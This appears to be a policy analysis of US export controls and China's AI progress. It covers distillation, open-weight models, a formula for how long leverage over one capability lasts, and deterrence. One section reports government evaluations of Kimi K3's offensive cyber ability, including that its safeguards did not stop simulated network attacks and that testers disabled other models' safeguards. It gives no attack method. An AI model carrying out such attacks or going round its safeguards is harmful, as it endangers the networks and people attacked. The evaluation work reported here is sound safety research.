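Chinese companies have contributed to the second trend. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, describes in written testimony to a House committee how DeepSeek reduced the computation and memory a model needs to relate the parts of a long text to each other. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) adopted this approach, and Moonshot developed a different method for texts of up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Because companies publish such methods, an improvement at one company soon helps the others.

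The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in the 23 months to October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. But part of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and the compute needed to train such a model probably falls much more slowly.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Heffernan's market commentary *United States vs China* (2026) reports IFP's estimate that this advantage would produce a 13-month lead without distillation. On that estimate, distillation cuts the lead by about half. The estimate is second-hand, and any such figure depends on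 guessing how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

The companies dispute how much distillation there is. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, and OpenAI linked a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot says the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the model's design. The American companies compete with Moonshot, and each side benefits if its own account is believed.

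Distillation also makes the follower dependent on the leader, whose newest models it needs to learn from. Chan told VOA that American efforts to stop distillation would affect Chinese developers sooner than the limits on rented chips. Distilled data helps refine existing models, while rented chips matter most for the long training runs that produce new ones.

### Open weights and the test of Kimi K3

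A developer that publishes a model's weights passes on whatever it gained from efficient methods, rented chips and distillation. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

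On 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warns that the results do not cover other abilities or predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

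Moonshot released the next candidate, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before that date and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, scores how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code it chooses on the target, while the best models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

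The other test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within a limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models had done so in six and seven out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

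The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have done worse. They could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so one success in ten is weak evidence of how an attack on a well-protected company would go.

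Kimi K3 is far behind the leading models on average, but it can sometimes carry out a complete attack on a small, weakly defended network. A threat to withhold that ability has little force once anyone with enough hardware can run the model. The United States can still withhold the ability to write the most serious kind of exploit, since Kimi K3 failed at it every time.

### Whether the controls caused the turn to open and efficient models

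Critics often say that the controls made Chinese developers more open and more efficient. If so, the threats have helped to weaken themselves. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this in policy documents, model releases, code and research papers.

Researchers counted how often developers copied the code of language-model projects to build on it ("forking"). Around major American policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls on compute. After October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less computation.

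Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as associations, and there are other explanations. The Chinese government was encouraging open and collaborative innovation by 2015, and both governments had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and the release drew researchers everywhere to language models. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, which gave Chinese developers a reason unrelated to chips to prefer open models.

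Alibaba is a difficult case for the claim about openness. It released more than 100 open-weight models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, yet it seems to have rented Nvidia chips for its most advanced training, so a shortage of training chips doesn't easily explain its choice. It may have published the weights because it lacked chips for serving users, since customers can then run a model on their own hardware. It may also just have wanted to attract developers, as newcomers to a market often do.

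The evidence about efficiency is stronger. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with American limits, and worked on moving data faster between these less capable chips. This response is closely connected to the restriction. But the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), cites a Brookings commentary that mentions tighter access to financing as well as export controls. A company with little money would economise on compute even if it could buy any chip.

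The controls probably caused some of the work on efficiency and gave companies one more reason to publish their models. The evidence does not support the larger claim that China would otherwise have kept its models closed.

### How long a threat over one capability lasts

Suppose a supplier wants to keep a state from one fixed capability, such as training a model as good as a particular American one. The capability needs R times the compute that the state has. Better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of e each year (here e is just a label for efficiency, not the mathematical constant), and the state's own compute grows by a factor of g. After t years the shortfall has shrunk by a factor of (e × g)ᵗ. The state reaches the capability when this equals R, which gives

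t = ln R / ln(e × g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows how long this window is for different values.

| Compute needed, relative to what the state has (R) | Yearly efficiency gain (e) | Yearly growth in compute (g) | Window in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

A g of 2 is close to IFP's forecast before the November rule, in which China's compute grows from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in a year. The values of e are assumptions. The formula also assumes that the state learns of new methods as soon as anyone else and can gather its chips in one place.

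In the third row, denial is perfect and the state's compute does not grow, but the window still lasts only about two years. In the fourth, the state starts ten times further behind than in the first, but the window only doubles. If tighter controls cut g from 2 to 1.5 but also spurred enough research to raise e from 3 to 4, the window would not change, because e × g would still be 6. The effect of controls on the window therefore depends partly on whether they caused the gains in efficiency.

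If a state's compute doubles every year, the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's model leaves it with about 71 percent of the compute it would have had. Under the formula, with an e of 3, that adds only about 2.3 months to the window, because better methods make up for the rest. ChinaTalk says that it models compute, not capability.

Distillation can shorten the window considerably. With R at 16, e at 6 and g at 2, the formula gives a window of about 13 months, the same as IFP's estimate without distillation. With e at 3, it gives about 19 months. Because the window depends on the logarithm of R, halving the window has the same effect as reducing R from 16 to 4. If distillation recovers half the lead, it helps Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their compute would.

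### A gap that closes and widens at once

The leader keeps adding compute while the other state catches up on one capability. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the other state's doubles, the ratio between them grows 2.5-fold a year. A ratio of 16 to 1 would become 40 to 1 after one year and 100 to 1 after two. In the first row of the table, the state reaches the capability after 1.3 years, when the leader has about 52 times as much compute.

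Both camps can therefore cite true figures. Supporters of denial cite the ratio as evidence that the controls are working. Critics say the controls have failed because China now has what the United States had not long ago. The ratio matters more if the supplier fears losing its military or commercial lead. But if the supplier fears a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as being able to attack a hospital's network, China's absolute level matters more, because the leader's further progress reduces that danger only by improving defences.

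As the ratio of the leader's compute to a follower's grows, the lag in models should eventually lengthen too. With e at 3 and g at 2, a state with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs 1.5 years to reach the leader's present level, and one with a fortieth needs 2.1 years. But AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had shortened up to mid-2026. Distillation could explain why, or a state's total compute may be a poor guide to how much its developers use for their best models.

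Several analysts now expect the lag to grow. Chan thinks it will widen in the near term, and CNBC reported that limits on Nvidia chips and on distillation could widen it through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom expert, told Global Times that the gap "could persist for quite some time", although he expects China to do well at making AI cheap and widely available. His remark carries some weight because Global Times is a state newspaper with little reason to exaggerate China's weakness.

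### Pressure to act before the leverage fades

A supplier that expects its leverage to fade has a reason to use it soon. If a cutoff would do its harm evenly over a 15-month window, a supplier that lets six months of it pass can threaten only 60 percent of the original harm. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports tight controls, argues that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the conditions of the competition.

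The target, by contrast, has an incentive to stall. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told Bloomberg that China's priority is to wean itself off the United States within two to three years. A government with such a plan can open talks, make small concessions and wait. A state making a threat over one capability therefore needs to set a deadline well within that period, and it needs more durable leverage if it is demanding a lasting change in policy.

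The same pressure is more dangerous under MAIM, where acting early means sabotage. A government that expects to lose the ability to stop a rival's project may attack on weaker evidence than it would otherwise require.

Withholding an AI model can also delay the wrong states. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats access to a restricted model as a race between groups that find substitutes at different rates. In his baseline, well-resourced adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and ordinary defenders take 1.43, so about 61 percent of these adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders have one after a year. Commey used illustrative rates rather than measured ones. Even so, his analysis fits one feature of the American order of June 2026, which cut off allied companies along with China although China had strong developers of its own. Commey does not conclude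 that open release is better, because it would also help less capable attackers who have no other way to get a comparable model.

His model also shows why closing one channel achieves less than it seems to. Suppose a state has four independent routes to a capability, each of which would take four years on average. The state needs only one to succeed, so its average wait is one year. If the supplier closes one route, the average wait rises to 16 months.

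### More states to deter, and less to see

As a capability gets cheaper, more states can reach it. If e × g is 6, a state with a tenth of another's compute reaches the same capability about 1.3 years later, and a state with a hundredth reaches it about 2.6 years later. A supplier that now has to deter one rival may then have to deter ten governments with different fears and different ties to it. It would have to give each one a clear demand and some assurance.

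Publishing a model can weaken these threats sooner, since a state that downloads it doesn't have to train one and no supplier can take it back. Governments can still threaten to punish a state for using the model in an attack, but that separate threat depends on finding out who was responsible.

Training also becomes harder to observe. If e is 3, a project that takes 10,000 H100s today will take about 3,300 in a year and 1,100 in two years. After about 2.3 years, it would fall below the roughly 760 H100s at which the remote-access rule begins to apply. Regulators would have to keep lowering a fixed compute limit to control the same capability, and each reduction would restrict more harmless users. A limit meant for the most advanced models has less of this problem because those projects keep growing.

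Washington may also lose information if it pushes Chinese developers out of foreign data centres. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. Those agencies would see even less if the companies used data centres in China. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research organisation, says a technologically autonomous China "certainly poses a greater risk of strategic surprise", though he does not think Washington could have kept it dependent indefinitely.

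### Leverage over large-scale use

The United States will probably keep its leverage longest over how widely China can use AI, because serving even a distilled or downloaded model to a large public takes many chips. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to an official estimate.

Efficiency also weakens this leverage because the cost of each answer keeps falling, though demand has grown too. China's domestic chips may weaken it more. Chinese analysts say that Huawei and Cambricon processors can already handle many inference tasks. If so, an American cutoff would hurt China most until those companies can make enough chips.

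A shortage that limits use is also hard to use as a threat, because it causes no sudden crisis and Beijing can decide which companies go without. From 17 February 2027, much of China's rented compute will depend on licences from BIS. If BIS refuses them all, China will have less compute, but Washington will have nothing left to withdraw. If BIS grants some for a limited time, Washington can threaten not to renew them, but Chinese developers can keep training in the meantime.
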